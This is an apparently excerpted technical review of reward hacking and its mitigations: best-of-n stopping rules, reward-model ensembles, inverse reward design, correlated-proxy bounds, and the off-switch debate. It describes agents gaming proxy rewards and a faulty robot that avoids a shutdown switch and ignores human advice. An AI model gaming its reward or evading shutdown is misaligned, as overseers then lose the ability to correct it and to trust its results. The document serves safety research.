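If developers can measure true quality on a sample of responses, they can estimate the peak directly. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare best-of-n to an auction in which the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize. Their HedgeTune algorithm uses responses with both proxy and true scores to estimate $Q(u)$, then finds the $n$ at which $V_n$ stops rising. In the example with junk in the top 1 percent, it would choose $n = 25$. They tested it with small proxies trained on noisy labels from a gold model, and it found the peak when one existed. When the proxy disagreed with the gold model throughout, the best choice was to use the reference policy unchanged.

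Khalaf and colleagues argue that the true score can change direction at most once as $n$ rises, which would make the peak easy to find. But Gui and colleagues' theorem allows the score to change direction as often as $Q(u)$ does, so it guarantees a single peak only if $Q(u)$ has one. If quality falls in the top 5 percent of scores but recovers in the top 0.1 percent, developers who stop at the first decline may miss a better result at a larger $n$.

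Gui and colleagues instead use half of the labelled data to choose a cap on $n$ and the other half to check that the cap helps. They also show that no sample can rule out a decline at a larger $n$ than the sample contains. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) proposes a rule that estimates the risk from proxy scores alone, by comparing the upper tails of the scores for correct and incorrect answers. The rule requires the scores to form two separate groups, with correct answers in the higher one, and a developer can't be sure of that without true labels.

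During reinforcement learning, developers can monitor a measure other than the proxy. *EvalStop* (2026) stops a run after an outside evaluation score falls a set number of times in a row, and keeps the best earlier version of the model. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), stopping when a detector found signs of reward hacking gave better results, as judged by GPT-4, than a KL penalty. Gao and colleagues had found that the penalty acted much like early stopping.

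Developers can also collect new comparisons on the optimised model's responses and retrain the proxy, which extends its observed range. With $k$ rounds of retraining over the same total distance, Gao and colleagues' curve implies an improvement of $b\,d\log k$, so each extra round helps less. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found this pattern in simulations with a gold model. Over-optimisation shrank with each round but never disappeared, and the improvement began to level off after three rounds.

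### Averaging several reward models

If each reward model makes different mistakes, a response that fools one may not fool the others. Suppose that every model's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and that any two models' errors have correlation $\rho$. The error of the average of $k$ models has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right).$$

Averaging five reward models cuts the error variance to a fifth of a single model's if their errors are independent, but only to 60 percent if the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, adding more models can't reduce the variance below half. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the models' average score is close enough to the gold reward across the reference policy's responses, gains in that score carry over to the gold reward.

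Across experiments, ensembles reduce over-optimisation but don't eliminate it. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reviews earlier tests in which a cautious way of combining the scores greatly reduced over-optimisation, especially when the training labels were noisy. Ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately (pretraining is the initial training on large amounts of text) than when they differed only in the later training on preferences. Even then, there were some failures that no member detected.

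In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), four language models judged solutions to school mathematics problems, and one of them was trained to maximise the judges' average approval. The other three came from different developers and stayed unchanged throughout. The trained model's accuracy improved at first, but with further training it fell while the average approval kept rising.

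### The gold model is also a proxy

Most of these experiments measure how well one reward model stands in for another. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their gold model can itself differ from what people want, and that their curves leave out this second gap. In the riddle example, the gold model scored the pothole above the correct answer, the sponge, so the search with 30,000 samples counted as a success by the gold score.

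This matters for choosing a stopping point. In the example with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, if the gold score overstates what people want by $0.05\,d^2$, the true curve is $d\,(1 - 0.30\,d)$, which peaks at $d = 1.67$, or about 43 samples instead of 147. If the gold model's errors grow with optimisation in this way, developers who rely on the gold curve will always stop too late. A larger gold model, such as Aouad and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter model, may have smaller errors, but it is still a reward model.

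The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes splitting human preference data in half and training a reward model on each half, one for optimisation and the other for testing. This method doesn't rely on a gold model. It can reveal errors that come from the particular comparisons in one half, but both models will share any mistake that the human judges made consistently.

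Problems with checkable answers provide better evidence because they don't need a gold model. The decline in mathematics accuracy under four judges, for example, can't be an artefact of one. Gui and colleagues also used checkable answers and found that declines under best-of-n were rare across several subjects and reward models. In one controlled test, when the reward model was given answers without the questions, accuracy peaked at 4 samples and had fallen by 6 percentage points by 256. When the model was given the questions too, there was no clear decline. In the public data they examined, every decline was in code generation, where an answer counts as correct if the program passes a set of tests.

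## The lava gridworld: an agent that treats its reward as evidence of the goal

In the language-model experiments, developers measured the link between proxy and true reward and used it to decide when to stop optimising. The model they were optimising had no information about the link. Developers could instead give the agent a model of that link, in one of three ways.

- As its objective: the agent maximises the expected true reward given the proxy, as a decision maker maximises induced utility.
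- As a bound or penalty: the agent pursues the proxy but holds back where the link is doubtful. The method in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) weakens the agent's learning wherever the proxy probably overstates the true reward, and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) prepares the agent for the worst reward that is still sufficiently correlated with the proxy.
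- As information: the agent learns how the proxy relates to the objective, perhaps from a written instruction, but its reward still depends only on the proxy.

An agent that merely knows how the proxy relates to the objective gains no reward by using that knowledge. If it maximises the proxy, it ranks its options by $x$ whatever it believes about $p(y \mid x)$. Any change in its behaviour must have another cause, such as a learned habit of following instructions.

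### When knowing the link changes a choice

An agent that maximises the expected true reward may choose the same option as one that trusts the proxy. Suppose an agent has 100 options. Each has a true value $y$ and a proxy score $x = y + e$, where the value and the error $e$ are independent and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the 100 scores is about 3.5 on average, but the option with that score has an average true value of only about 1.8. An agent that knows how the scores relate to the true values halves every score, as in the earlier example of a reward model with normal errors. This corrects its forecast of the true value, but it still picks the same option because halving doesn't change which score is highest.

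The winning score tends to be too high because a large error in an option's favour helps it win. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). In their simplest example, three options are all truly worth zero, and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1. Every estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. This overestimate shrinks as the true values move further apart, since a clearly better option wins whatever the errors are. Smith and Winkler corrected some of their simulated figures in 2007, but the pattern still held.

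Their remedy is to adjust each estimate for its reliability before comparing the options. If the error has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the other assumptions stay the same, the adjusted value is

$$E[y \mid x] = \frac{x}{1+\sigma^2}.$$

The choice can change when errors differ between options. A score of 2 with an error of 0.5 is worth 2 / 1.25 = 1.6, while a score of 3 with an error of 2 is worth 3 / 5 = 0.6. An agent that trusts the scores picks the second option and loses 1 point of expected value. Similarly, if the agent with 100 options could have 2 points for certain, it should take them and reject the option that scores 3.5.

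A link model therefore helps an agent choose if it shows where the proxy is less reliable. But the designers of a proxy often don't know this, because they haven't thought of the situations in which the proxy will fail.

### Inferring the true reward from the designed one

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed a way for an agent to work out which parts of its reward to doubt. In the paper's example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests the robot on dirt and grass but never thinks of lava, so the reward she writes has no penalty for it. A robot that takes this reward literally may drive into lava. With inverse reward design, the robot treats the written reward as evidence of what she wants, and assumes she chose it because it led to good behaviour in the environment where she tested it.

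The reward for a path is a weighted sum of its features, such as the number of grass cells it crosses. Write $\tilde w$ for the weights the designer wrote down and $w$ for a possible set of true weights. When the agent optimises $\tilde w$ in the training environment, its paths have average features $\phi(\tilde w)$, which are truly worth $w \cdot \phi(\tilde w)$. The likelihood of the designer writing $\tilde w$ is

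$$P(\tilde w \mid w) \propto \exp\{\beta\, w \cdot \phi(\tilde w)\},$$

where $\beta$ measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. If only two rewards were available, leading to behaviour truly worth 5 and 3, a designer with $\beta = 1$ would choose the better one 88 percent of the time. With $\beta = 2$ this rises to 98 percent.

Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the agent's belief about the true weights after seeing the written ones:

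$$P(w \mid \tilde w) \propto P(w)\,\frac{\exp\{\beta\, w \cdot \phi(\tilde w)\}}{\int \exp\{\beta\, w \cdot \phi(v)\}\,dv}.$$

Here $P(w)$ is the agent's prior belief, and the integral covers every reward $v$ the designer could have written. Without this denominator, the agent would favour true rewards that give a high value to every kind of behaviour, even though such rewards don't explain why the designer chose $\tilde w$ over the alternatives.

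This posterior is a link model, but it links whole reward functions rather than levels of a proxy and an objective. It comes from an assumption about how designers work, whereas the earlier link models came from outcome data or expert judgement.

No path in the training environment crosses lava, so the lava entry of $\phi(v)$ is zero for every reward the designer could have written. The lava weight therefore drops out of both the numerator and the denominator. If the prior treats the weights as independent, seeing the reward changes the agent's belief about how much the designer values grass but not its belief about lava. The agent's remaining uncertainty about lava is a built-in warning that lava lies outside the observed range. The link models for air pollution and river flow had no such warning.

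The integral is hard to compute because the agent has to solve a planning problem for every reward $v$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One uses a random sample of rewards. The other treats the written reward as a set of $\beta$ demonstrations of good behaviour in the training environment and infers the true reward from them. A more trusted designer therefore counts as having given more demonstrations.

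### Planning for the worst case

An agent that is uncertain about the reward weight of lava may still enter it. Suppose the agent loses 1 point per step and considers lava weights of −10, 0 and +10 equally likely. The straight route to the target takes 6 steps and crosses one lava cell, while a detour takes 10 steps and avoids lava.

| Lava weight | Straight route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −16 | −10 |
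| 0 | −6 | −10 |
| +10 | 4 | −10 |
| Average | −6 | −10 |
| Worst case | −16 | −10 |

An agent that maximises the expected reward takes the straight route. Its uncertainty has no effect, because maximising an expected reward over several possible reward functions is the same as maximising their average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore used the posterior to limit the agent's plans. Their planner draws a sample of weights $w_1, \dots, w_N$ from the posterior and chooses the path $\xi$ that does best under the least favourable of them:

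$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\; \min_{i}\; w_i \cdot \phi(\xi).$$

This agent takes the detour. The researchers got more reliable results when the planner found the worst weights separately for each step instead of once for the whole path. For each kind of terrain, the sample then needs only one set of weights that captures the danger, rather than a single set that captures the dangers of all the terrains at once.

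Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. Suppose paths A and B are worth 5 and 4 under one possible reward, but 1 and 3 under another. Their worst cases are 1 and 3, so the planner chooses B. Adding 10 points to both paths under the second reward doesn't change which path is better under that reward, but the worst cases become 5 and 4, and the planner switches to A.

To avoid such arbitrary results, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured each reward relative to a baseline. If the baseline is the starting cell, a very uncertain agent tends to stay where it is. The average behaviour in training worked best as a baseline in their preliminary tests, perhaps because the test maps closely resembled the training map.

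### The lava experiments

The experiments used a gridworld, a simulated map of square cells on which the agent moves one cell at a time. The training map was 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass. On the test maps, 5 percent of cells were lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared how often agents entered lava when they used inverse reward design and when they took the written reward literally. They ran four versions of this comparison.

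In the simplest version, the agent had a separate feature for each kind of terrain, including lava. The researchers drew the written weights at random, so an agent that took them literally avoided lava only by chance. The agents that used inverse reward design treated the lava weight as untested and avoided lava.

Another version imitated reward hacking. Two sensors gave matching readings for every cell in training, but on the test maps lava registered as the target on one sensor and as grass on the other. Suppose the target is worth 1 and grass −0.2. Rewards based on either sensor explain the designer's choice equally well, so a lava cell may be worth 1 or −0.2. The real target is worth 1 under both rewards, so the worst-case planner goes there. Agents that took the reward literally went to the false targets more often. The method resembles averaging several reward models, but the agent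 generates the alternative rewards itself by finding those that would have worked equally well in training.

The two harder versions removed the lava feature. Instead, the agent saw 50 numbers for each cell, whose distribution depended on the terrain. In one version, the researchers fitted the written reward to these numbers by linear regression on 1,000 samples of dirt, grass and target. Inverse reward design still kept the agent out of lava, with results close to those of the simpler versions. Three kinds of terrain determine only a few combinations of the 50 weights, so many of the rewards that fit the training map differ in the value they give lava, and some penalise it.

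In the other, software first classified every cell as dirt, grass or target, and the reward depended on that label. All the agents did much worse. If a map has several lava cells, the classifier has a fair chance of labelling at least one as target, which makes that cell attractive to a literal agent. Inverse reward design also did badly, because it had to infer both the reward and the uncertainty about it from behaviour planned on the classified map. A designer who reduces what the agent sees to a few familiar categories may remove the signs that something is unfamiliar.

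Counting entries into lava doesn't measure what the agent loses by being cautious, so an agent that never left its starting cell would get a perfect score. The designers in these experiments were simulated, and any errors they made were random. A real designer might make the same kind of mistake repeatedly, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left such systematic errors to later work.

### A prior that leaves out the harm

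Worst-case planning protects the agent only from harms that its prior includes. If the agent in the route example considers only lava weights of −2, 0 and +2, the worst case for the straight route is −8, so the agent drives through the lava.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a subtler version of this problem. Suppose the agent sees terrain as mixtures of red, green and blue light, and considers only rewards that are weighted sums of the three. Yellow light is red plus green, so the value of a yellow target must equal the value of red lava plus the value of green grass. Any such reward that ranks the target above grass therefore gives lava a positive value. Every reward in the agent's sample does this, so planning for the worst case gives the agent no reason to avoid lava.

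*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar experimental result. The true rewards depended on interactions between features, but the agent assumed that the reward was a simple weighted sum of them. It became confident about what the true reward was, then performed badly in new environments. Low uncertainty in the posterior can therefore be a sign that the agent has considered too few possible rewards.

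The cautious agent can also err by avoiding something valuable. In the route example, if the lava weight were +10, the unfamiliar red cell would be valuable and the straight route would be worth 4. The agent would then give up 14 points by taking the detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their planner avoids a giant pot of gold as readily as lava if neither appeared in training. They expected asking the designer to be a better use of the posterior.

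If the agent in the same example asks for the lava weight before it sets out, it can take the detour when the weight is −10 and the straight route otherwise, for an average reward of (−10 − 6 + 4) / 3 = −4. This is better than the −6 from maximising expected reward without asking and the −10 from planning for the worst case. Asking is therefore worthwhile for any agent that maximises expected reward, if asking reduces its reward by less than 2 points.

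### Confident agents and the off switch

Uncertainty about the goal can also give an agent a reason to accept correction. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, analyses a robot that knows its estimate of the utility may be wrong. Suppose the robot thinks a plan has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10. Going ahead is worth 2 on average. If the robot first waits for a person who knows the plan's value and will switch it off if the plan is harmful, the average is 0.6 × 10 = 6. But a robot that is certain the plan is worth 10 expects to gain nothing by waiting, even if its estimate is wrong.

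Carey (2017) turned this last point into an objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. (CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a robot learns a person's goals by interacting with them.) In his example, the robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth $2 - 52\theta$, where $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the person knows which. In 10 percent of cases, a programming error flips a sign, so the robot believes that the risky action is worth $2 + 52\theta$. The faulty robot then prefers the risky action whatever it learns about $\theta$, and ignores the person's advice. In the 5 percent of cases where it is faulty and $\theta$ is 1, it loses 50 points. These cases contribute −2.5 to the average and the other 95 percent contribute at most 1.9, so deploying the robot loses points on average.

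An off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it, but one that always works does. The person orders the safe action and shuts the robot down if it does something else, which earns 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 on average. However, a faulty robot that knows about the switch will, if it can, avoid situations where anyone can use it. Rewarding the robot for shutting down creates a different problem, because a large enough reward makes a working robot shut down too. Carey also tried giving the robot exactly the reward it would have earned by carrying on, but it then avoids the switch for even a trivial benefit.

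Researchers disagree about how damaging this is. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether such agents should treat a shutdown command only as evidence about the reward. Milli and colleagues proved that an agent with the correct posterior loses nothing on average by departing from a person's orders. Carey accepts the theorem but doubts that programmers can guarantee the correct posterior. He also concedes that giving an agent autonomy would be pointless if it always deferred.

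Milli and colleagues also proposed a check on the agent's model. The agent obeys for a trial period and compares the person's orders with its own predictions. It starts to act on its own judgement only if those predictions were accurate. Carey replies that some errors would pass this test. Suppose an agent can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and records both as the same action. It will predict the person's orders perfectly and then carry out the bad action every time, so if the good action was shutting down, it will never shut down.

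Carey chose the sign error and its 10 percent probability for the example, so he shows that the failure is possible but not how common it would be. But the experiment by Mindermann and colleagues suggests that a much more ordinary mistake, leaving out interactions between features, can also make an agent confidently wrong. As a solution, Carey prefers a small shutdown module that overrides the rest of the system and is simple enough for engineers to verify. The robot would also need some incentive to keep the module in place. Carey thinks this is feasible but doesn't demonstrate it.

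### Getting more evidence from the designer

Mindermann and colleagues later tried to give the agent more evidence about the true reward by letting it ask the designer to compare possible rewards. In their example, Alice adjusts the reward for a flight-booking assistant until it picks a $7 nonstop flight. She dislikes overnight flights but never had to say so, and the assistant later books one because it is cheap. Plain inverse reward design can't predict this mistake, since it learns only which behaviour was best in training. The improved assistant asks her to choose between a reward that selects a $6 overnight flight and one that selects an $8 daytime flight. Her answer shows how much she dislikes flying overnight, even though neither flight is the best available.

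Mindermann and colleagues tested this on simulated flight bookings and a navigation task, with a computer model answering as the designer. After as few as five questions, each offering a small random set of rewards, the agent made better choices in new environments than it did with plain inverse reward design. Choosing questions by how informative they were expected to be helped further. The agent still couldn't learn about lava if the training environment contained none, because every reward in a question would lead to lava-free behaviour. They suggest that the agent could also help design the environments. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) combines questions of this kind with risk-averse planning.

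*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) tested a related method with users, who wrote a separate reward for each training environment. The robot combined these rewards into one posterior. Users found this easier than writing a single reward that worked in every environment, and the robot performed better. The method helped most when the overall task was complicated but each environment needed only a simple reward.

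Sources of evidence can also contradict each other. In an example from *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021), Alice says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. If the agent learns one reward from her words and another from her actions, Bayes' rule can give a meaningless posterior, because every possible true reward makes one of the two sources extremely improbable. The paper's method instead looks for rewards that would explain mixtures of the two behaviours. Judged by the true reward, following any of these rewards is at least as good as following the worse of the two learned rewards.

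The method was tested in a simulated kitchen where flour can become pasta or dough, and dough can become cake or toast. Both sources of information about Alice's preferences mildly favoured pasta, but one strongly favoured cake and the other toast. The agent made dough, which left cake and toast possible but ruled out pasta. A variant that allowed for separate errors in each weight left the flour alone, in case Alice wanted pasta. This variant gives more protection against mistaken sources, but if the sources are right that she wants either cake or toast, it could safely have made the dough.

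### How much a fixed reward has to convey

An agent that maximises expected true reward can cause serious harm even if its link model is correct. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study a highly capable agent whose reward depends only on outcomes and stays fixed while the agent learns about the world. Their results cover the case where this reward equals the expected true reward given everything the designer has conveyed.

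In their simplest example, each outcome is either safe or unsafe. Safe outcomes are rare, but a policy chosen at random usually leads to one, much as an untrained robot falls over and lies there harmlessly. Suppose one outcome in 1,000 is safe, but 95 percent of policies lead to a safe outcome. If the reward provides little information about which outcomes are safe, the agent steers towards an outcome that is almost certainly unsafe, and would have done better to act at random. The surrogacy condition fails here because an outcome is much more likely to be safe if a randomly chosen policy produced it, but the reward doesn't depend on how the outcome came about.

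Marklund and colleagues calculate how much information the reward must carry about the designer's preferences to avoid this. For the simple example, the minimum number of bits is

$$\frac{1}{p}\left[V\log_2\frac{V}{q} + (1-V)\log_2\frac{1-V}{1-q}\right],$$

where $q$ is the share of outcomes that are safe, $V$ is the chance of a safe result that the designer requires, and $p$ is the chance that the agent can bring about any particular outcome. The requirement grows as $p$ falls because the designer has to identify enough safe outcomes for at least one to be attainable. With $q$ = 0.001, $V$ = 0.5 and $p$ equal to one in a million, the reward must carry about 4 million bits. That is only half a megabyte, but Marklund and colleagues think a realistic case would need far more. For a coding agent that runs a company's software, they suggest that describing a single outcome might take terabytes,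 and that the designer might need to describe millions or billions of them.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that learning about one outcome reveals nothing about any other. People's preferences aren't like that, since someone who wants to avoid a blackout on Monday presumably also wants to avoid one on Tuesday. Marklund and colleagues also consider outcomes that fall into groups, with the agent able to generalise perfectly within each group but not between them. They argue that the requirement would still be very large, but leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to later work.

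They suggest two remedies. Designers can limit how strongly the agent optimises, for example by stopping training early or keeping it close to a safe policy. Under fairly mild conditions and with the right limit, some reward that contains little information can still produce a better result than doing nothing. Alternatively, the agent can keep learning what people want while it acts, by asking questions and observing their reactions. Their proofs cover only rewards fixed in advance, so how much continual learning would reduce the danger remains an open question.

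## Agents given only the correlation between proxy and true reward

Marklund and colleagues suggested keeping an agent close to a safe policy, which leaves open how close it must stay. The better the proxy tracks the true reward, the further the agent can safely move. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) calculate a limit on this distance from a single number, the correlation between the two rewards. Their agent needs neither a link model for each level of the proxy nor the prior over possible rewards that inverse reward design requires.

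### Reward hacking as a broken correlation

Designers tend to choose a proxy with ordinary behaviour in mind. In one of the paper's examples, a few self-driving cars share a simulated highway with human drivers. The true objective is to keep commutes short, and the proxy is the average speed of all the cars. When everyone drives normally, higher speeds are correlated with shorter commutes. But an agent that maximises average speed learns to stop a car on the on-ramp, so traffic on the highway flows freely while the cars on the ramp wait indefinitely.

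Laidlaw and colleagues define a correlated proxy as one whose correlation $r$ with the true reward is positive across the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy does. Requiring a positive correlation excludes absurd proxies, such as the true reward with its sign flipped, because nobody would call it a hack when maximising one of those gives a bad result. The two rewards can still differ by any amount in situations that the reference policy never reaches. Joar Skalse and colleagues had earlier proposed a much stricter definition, and found that essentially only a rescaled copy of the true reward could count as unhackable under it.

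Using the reference policy as the threshold has a drawback. If the reference policy is poor, an agent can exploit a flaw in the proxy and still do better than the reference, and this won't count as hacking under the definition.

### How far the agent can move

Rescale both rewards so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. Call the rescaled proxy $x$ and the rescaled true reward $y$. Then

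$$y = r\,x + \sqrt{1-r^2}\;v,$$

where $v$ is the part of the true reward that is uncorrelated with the proxy. It also has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Nobody knows what $v$ contains, and any direct effects of the agent's actions may be in it.

Suppose a new policy raises the average of $x$ by $G$. The average of $y$ rises by $rG$, plus $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times whatever happens to the average of $v$. The size of that unknown change depends on how differently the new policy behaves. Let $\mu_0(s,a)$ be the share of time that the reference policy spends in state $s$ taking action $a$, and $\mu(s,a)$ the same share for the new policy, with both giving less weight to the distant future. The chi-squared divergence between them is

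$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a}\frac{\bigl(\mu(s,a)-\mu_0(s,a)\bigr)^2}{\mu_0(s,a)}.$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of $v$ can't fall by more than $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Therefore

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; r\,G - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}.$$

With $r = 0.8$ and a proxy gain of 1, the true reward rises by at least 0.2 if $\chi^2 = 1$, but could fall by as much as 0.4 if $\chi^2 = 4$.

The theorem in *Correlated Proxies* has a slightly different form, because its proof bounds the gap $x - r\,y$ instead of $v$:

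$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(G - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* sharpens the result further. The part of the agent's departure that raises the proxy can't also lower $v$, so $\chi^2$ can be replaced by $\chi^2 - G^2$:

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; r\,G - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - G^2}.$$

The correlation $r$ alone cannot give a better bound, because for every policy some true reward with that correlation produces exactly this result. The three bounds compare as follows for $r = 0.8$ and $G = 1$.

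| $\chi^2$ | Simple derivation | *Correlated Proxies* | Sharpened bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.20 | +0.50 | +0.80 |
| 2 | −0.05 | +0.19 | +0.20 |
| 4 | −0.40 | −0.25 | −0.24 |

Both published bounds reach zero when the proxy gain $G$ equals $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$. To rule out hacking, the proxy gain must exceed $0.6\sqrt{\chi^2}$ when $r = 0.8$ and $0.95\sqrt{\chi^2}$ when $r = 0.3$. The proxy gain can never exceed $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, so with a weakly correlated proxy, hacking can be ruled out only if the gain is close to this maximum.

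The bounds also require the new policy to avoid every state and action that the reference policy never visits. Since $\mu_0$ is zero there, visiting any of them makes $\chi^2$ infinite. For example, if the reference policy never crossed lava, the bounds give no guarantee for a new policy that enters lava even once.

To use the result, Laidlaw and colleagues train the agent to maximise the proxy reward minus $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$, where $\lambda$ is $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times the proxy's standard deviation under the reference policy. They estimate $\chi^2$ from the output of a second neural network, which learns to distinguish the agent's states and actions from the reference policy's.

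### Why the penalty covers states, and why it is chi-squared

The KL penalty that developers use for language models compares the agent's actions with the reference policy's in each state, but small differences can add up over a long task. One of the test settings simulates a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the proxy rewards saving money on insulin. If an agent gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy each time, each decision is nearly the same as the reference policy's, but the patient's blood sugar ends up far outside the healthy range.

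*Correlated Proxies* proves that a penalty on actions alone can't rule out hacking, whichever standard measure of divergence it uses. In the proof's example, the agent starts in a good state, and the reference policy has a small chance at each step of leaving it for a bad one. The proxy wrongly scores the bad state higher. If the agent raises the chance of leaving from 1 percent to 2 percent, its actions hardly change, but its time in the good state falls by about a third, which a penalty on the states visited would register.

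The choice of chi-squared over KL divergence matters most for rare behaviour. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, raising the probability of some responses from one in a billion to 1 percent gives a KL divergence of only 0.15 but a chi-squared divergence of about 100,000. KL grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities, whereas chi-squared grows with the ratio itself.

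For a chatbot that gives one response to each prompt, penalising states adds nothing, because the prompt comes from a dataset and the model can't influence it. Laidlaw and colleagues expect penalising states to matter once developers train models on long conversations or on tasks that involve tools.

### Tests in simulation

Besides traffic and insulin, the researchers tested a simulated pandemic, a chatbot and a small gridworld. In the pandemic, the agent sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy omits the political damage its decisions cause. The chatbot's proxy is a reward model with 70 million parameters, and a model with 8 billion parameters represents the true reward. In the gridworld, a robot waters tomatoes but also gets proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato appears watered.

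The reference policies came from practical sources. For example, the traffic policy imitated a standard model of human driving, and the pandemic policy imitated a mixture of hand-written rules and strategies that governments had used. In every setting, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the reference policy, but maximising the proxy alone made the true reward much worse. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs (higher is better).

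| Setting | Reference policy | Proxy alone | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |
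| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

For insulin, nearly all the improvement came from penalising states instead of actions alone, since a KL penalty on states and actions scored −48.9. For the pandemic, a KL penalty on states scored best, at −10.24. The chatbot results favour chi-squared more clearly. When the language model GPT-4o mini compared the chatbot's responses with the reference policy's, one of the five runs with a KL penalty won only 12 percent of the comparisons, while all five with chi-squared won between 52 and 54 percent.

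These figures are for the best penalty strength in each setting, which the researchers found using the true reward. A designer who can't measure the true reward could easily choose a worse one. In traffic, halving the best strength barely changed the median but made the results vary enormously between runs. Halving it again brought back full reward hacking, with a score of about −54.

### What staying close costs

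Training on the true reward gives a rough estimate of how much improvement was possible. By this measure, the chi-squared penalty achieved 84 percent of the possible gain in traffic and 86 percent in insulin, but only 11 percent in the pandemic. Perhaps the best pandemic strategies differ greatly from anything in the reference policy's mixture, in which case no method that stays close to that policy could find them.

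The agent can also miss an available improvement. *Correlated Proxies* constructs cases where a better policy raises both rewards and visits nothing new, but the bound can't exceed zero. In one such case, $r$ is 0.5 and the reference policy divides its time equally among three things.

| | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Good action in situation A | 1 | 1 |
| Bad action in situation A | 0 | −1 |
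| Situation B, where actions make no difference | −1 | 0 |

An agent that always takes the good action in situation A raises the true reward by 0.82 standard deviations. But the agent can't infer this from $r$ alone, and even the sharpened bound is consistent with a loss of 0.41. An agent that maximises the bound therefore keeps taking the bad action half the time. With a full link model, it would have known that a proxy reward of 1 always comes with a true reward of 1, and a proxy reward of 0 with a true reward of −1.

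### Planning for the worst consistent reward

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* uses the sharpened bound as the agent's objective. This objective covers every possible true reward with a fixed mean and standard deviation under the reference policy and a correlation of exactly $r$ with the proxy. For any policy, a formula gives the worst of these rewards, so the algorithm doesn't have to search for it. In each round, the algorithm runs the current policy, estimates $G$ and $\chi^2$, and adjusts the policy to improve its worst case.

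The set of possible rewards includes many that no designer would want, so a second version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between cars, with no negative weights. Designers can then use the weights of the worst-case reward to see which features make a policy vulnerable. In traffic, the worst-case reward for the general planner's policy had almost all its weight on the distance between cars.

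The researchers compared the general planner with the chi-squared penalty in the same five settings, using their own training runs. The worst-case scores below are in standard deviations of the true reward, and the reference policy scores zero.

| Setting | Reference, true reward | Penalty, true reward | Planner, true reward | Penalty, worst case | Planner, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
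| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Chatbot | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |

The planner had a better worst case in every environment, but it gave up some true reward in traffic, the chatbot and the gridworld. In traffic and the pandemic, the researchers also tested it on 1,000 plausible rewards drawn at random instead of only the worst one. Its results were on average higher and less variable than the penalty's over a wide range of correlations.

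However, every worst case in the table is negative, so the bound doesn't guarantee that any of these policies beats the reference policy, even though most of them did. Repeating the reference policy would score zero, so a planner that fully achieved its aim could never score below that. The negative numbers must come from imperfect training or from errors in estimating $\chi^2$. The researchers found the original method trained its second network too little, and the agent still visited places the reference policy never went. More training reduced these visits, but they suspect the network still misses rare events.

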